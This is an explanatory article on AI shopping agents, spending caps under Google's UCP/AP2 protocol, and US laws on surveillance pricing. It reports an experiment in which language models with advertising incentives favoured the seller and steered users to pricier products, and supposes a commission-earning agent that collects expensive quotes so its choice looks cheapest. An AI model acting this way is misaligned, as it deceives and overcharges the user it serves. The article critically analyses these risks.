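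Waiting is worth $6 more than buying now, before counting the inconvenience of a week without the shoes. If she would pay $10 extra to have them this weekend, the agent should buy now. The agent can't infer that preference from the cap, so it needs to ask her how soon she wants the shoes and what they are worth to her.

The agent could also show the $130 quote to the shop that asked for $140, which lets it bargain without mentioning the cap. Under UCP, merchants publish the keys for checking their signatures, so the second shop can verify that the quote is real. But knowing the price it has to beat, the second shop might drop only to $129 when it would otherwise have gone lower.

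### What the user can check afterwards

AP2's mandates and receipts show what the user authorised and what the agent bought, but not why the agent chose that offer. To show why, the agent has to keep the signed checkouts it turned down. In the shoe example, a record of the $195, $140 and $130 quotes would let the user confirm that her agent accepted the cheapest. If the agent also recorded its threshold and its estimate of search costs, she could see why it stopped looking. To stop the agent from inventing a convenient threshold later, the shopping app could send her a hash of the stopping rule before the search began and reveal the rule afterwards.

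She can check the reason for each refusal, which she can't do under a randomised cap. But the record leaves out any shop the agent didn't visit, even if it was cheaper. An agent that earns commission from a retailer could collect three genuine quotes from expensive shops and accept the cheapest.

A user also cannot tell from her own records whether the merchant offered somebody else a lower price. Lindsay Owens, who heads the Groundwork Collaborative, a US economic policy think tank, told a Senate subcommittee in August 2026 that detecting a personalised price means comparing prices across users, devices and locations. She called this an impossible task for most consumers (Owens, 2026, *Your Data, Their Profit*). A shopping app with many users could compare the item prices in their signed checkouts, leaving out names, addresses and delivery charges. If users with $200 caps regularly paid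 more for the same item than users with $130 caps on the same day, the app would have evidence to show a regulator.

Owens's main concern about shopping agents is whether they serve the user or the seller. She cites an experiment by researchers at the University of Washington and Princeton in which language models with advertising incentives favoured the company over the user, including by steering users to more expensive products. She also reports that shoppers who use Walmart's assistant, Sparky, spend about 35% more than those who don't. The Sparky figure is weaker evidence, because people who already planned to spend more may be more likely to use the assistant. Keeping a spending threshold private does not protect the user if the agent works for the seller.

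### The dispute over Google's protocol

Owens had criticised UCP as soon as Google announced it on January 11, 2026. Storyboard18's *Google's AI shopping push sparks consumer backlash over fears of 'surveillance pricing'* (2026) quotes a post on X in which she called the announcement "Big/bad news for consumers". She objected to "personalized upselling", which she described as analysing people's chat data and using it to overcharge them. In another post, she warned that combining search history, AI conversations and retailers' data could lead to surveillance pricing, which means charging people different prices for the same item based on their personal data.

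Google replied two days later that her claims about pricing were inaccurate. It said it did not let merchants charge more on Google than on their own websites. It also said that upselling meant showing people premium products they might want, and that users would still choose what to buy. Merchants could use its Direct Offers pilot to offer a lower price or extras such as free shipping, but not to raise prices. PPC Land's *Google's shopping AI sparks surveillance pricing debate* (2026) reproduces these statements, along with Owens's reply to another critic that UCP's eventual capabilities seemed to go further than he described. According to Storyboard18, a Google spokesperson also said the company's Business Agent could not change a retailer's prices based on an individual user's data.

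Google's rule blocks the simplest way to exploit a cap. A merchant that lists shoes at $120 on its own site can't show them at $195 on Google to a user with a $200 cap. The rule helps less if the merchant lists the shoes at $200 and offers $120 to shoppers it thinks would refuse to pay more. Both prices would appear to comply, since neither is above the list price, and the user with the $200 cap could pay $200. Upselling can also use up the rest of a cap if the agent accepts a $190 pair that the user didn't need.

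The rule is also Google's policy, and it applies to prices on Google. Other companies can use UCP, whose AP2 extension requires the merchant to sign its price but doesn't compare that price with the one on the merchant's site. In her August testimony, Owens said that consumers couldn't rely on a rule from a platform whose paying customers are retailers. She gave no example of a merchant using UCP to overcharge. Her argument is about whether the system makes overcharging possible and who has an interest in preventing it, while Google's reply is about what the system currently allows.

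### Laws that require disclosure

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025. A business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price must display this notice beside it: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". According to *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Takes Effect* (2025), the act exempts insurers, some financial companies and certain subscription discounts, and the state attorney general must notify a business of a violation and give it a chance to correct it. The penalty can reach $1,000 per violation.

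The act doesn't ban personalised prices (Jacobs, *Online shoppers in New York are seeing a new warning*). Retailers challenged the notice as a violation of their right to free speech, but a federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025 (Wang, *NY Wins Right to Enforce Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Rules*). In January 2026, the attorney general asked the grocery delivery company Instacart for information about reports of large price differences between shoppers.

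Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026) quotes the act's definition of personal data, which includes anything that could reasonably be linked to a specific consumer or device. A cap in a signed mandate would probably qualify. If it does, a merchant whose software read the $200 cap and set the next price at $195 would have to display the notice but could still charge $195.

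A notice is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and when the user is absent, her agent may be the only one to see it. The agent could respond by getting another quote or by passing the notice on to her before buying, but the notice is pointless if the agent considers only the total.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is also concentrating on disclosure. On August 19, 2026, it proposed a policy statement on how existing law against unfair and deceptive practices applies to personalised prices. National Law Review's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) describes three kinds of conduct that might break that law:

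- A business fails to disclose clearly that a price is personalised, on what basis, and from what types of data.
- It advertises a "special price" that is actually higher because of what it knows about the customer, such as her estimated willingness to pay.
- It collects, uses or shares personal data for pricing without adequate disclosure or consent.

A merchant that read a $200 cap and offered $120 shoes at a "special price" of $195 would fit the second description closely. But the FTC acknowledges that Congress has not given it the power to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances. The comment period on the proposed statement closed on September 25 with more than 3,700 responses.

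The FTC is also gathering evidence. In 2024 it ordered eight companies that supply pricing tools to provide information, and its staff published early findings in January 2025. According to Owens, these suppliers claimed that their tools could increase a client's revenue by 2% to 5%, a figure that doesn't measure how much any one buyer overpays. On October 28, 2026, the FTC (2026) ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to answer questions about their use of personal data, but it didn't prohibit any price. National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders* (2026) notes that such studies need no specific law enforcement purpose, though they often lead to investigations.

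### Laws that ban personalised prices

Several states and cities have gone further than requiring disclosure. Maryland's ban, which took effect on October 1, 2026, forbids grocery chains and delivery services from using personal data to raise an individual's price, with penalties of up to $10,000 for a first offence. Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *Maryland Becomes First US State to Ban Surveillance Pricing for Groceries* say the law doesn't define a baseline price. A store could therefore set a high price for everybody and present lower prices as discounts. Google's rule has the same gap. Maryland's law also exempts loyalty programmes, and only the attorney general can sue.

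New Jersey's Fair Price Protection Act, which the governor signed on July 23, 2026, applies to groceries and other covered goods from August 1, 2027. It bans prices that differ between people because an algorithm set, adjusted or recommended them using personal data, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Enacts Laws Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and Consumer Cost Protections* (2026). Consumers can sue, so signed checkouts from a shopping app could become useful evidence. Connecticut is the other state with a ban, according to The News' *New Jersey approves landmark consumer protection law against 'surveillance pricing'*.

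New York may go from requiring disclosure of surveillance pricing to banning it. State lawmakers passed the One Fair Price Act in June 2026, according to Campbell (2026) in *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*. It would stop companies from using personal data to set individual prices but still allow loyalty and senior discounts. In the Bronx Times' *Governor Hochul*, the bill's sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it that autumn. In November, the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 for its own ban, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. The mayor supports it and has 30 days to sign, according to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*.

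These bans concern how a seller sets a price, so they should apply whether a person or an agent receives it. New Jersey's definition seems to cover a merchant whose software reads a user's cap and sets that user's price just below it. Courts have not yet settled how such laws apply to shopping agents.

A merchant can exploit caps without using personal data. It can raise its price for everybody to match a typical cap, or lower one public price on a fixed schedule until each satisficing agent buys. Neither practice appears to fall under a rule against individual prices based on personal data.

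A strict ban could also stop a merchant from lowering its price for a user who chooses to show it a low cap. Maryland's approach would allow such a discount because it forbids only increases. WHYY's *New Jersey Gov. Sherrill signs the Fair Price Protection Act* reports that the governor says the law isn't aimed at discounts, but that the state's main business association fears shops will drop some coupons and loyalty schemes because of the law's limits on customer data.

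Another approach is to regulate the agent. Owens argues that an AI agent spending a consumer's money should have the same duties as a human broker or lawyer, who must act in the client's best interest and disclose conflicts. She cites Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which he published as a discussion draft in June 2026, as one such proposal. Such a duty could make it unlawful for an agent to accept $195 when it knew of a $130 offer for the same shoes, even if the merchant had broken no pricing rule.
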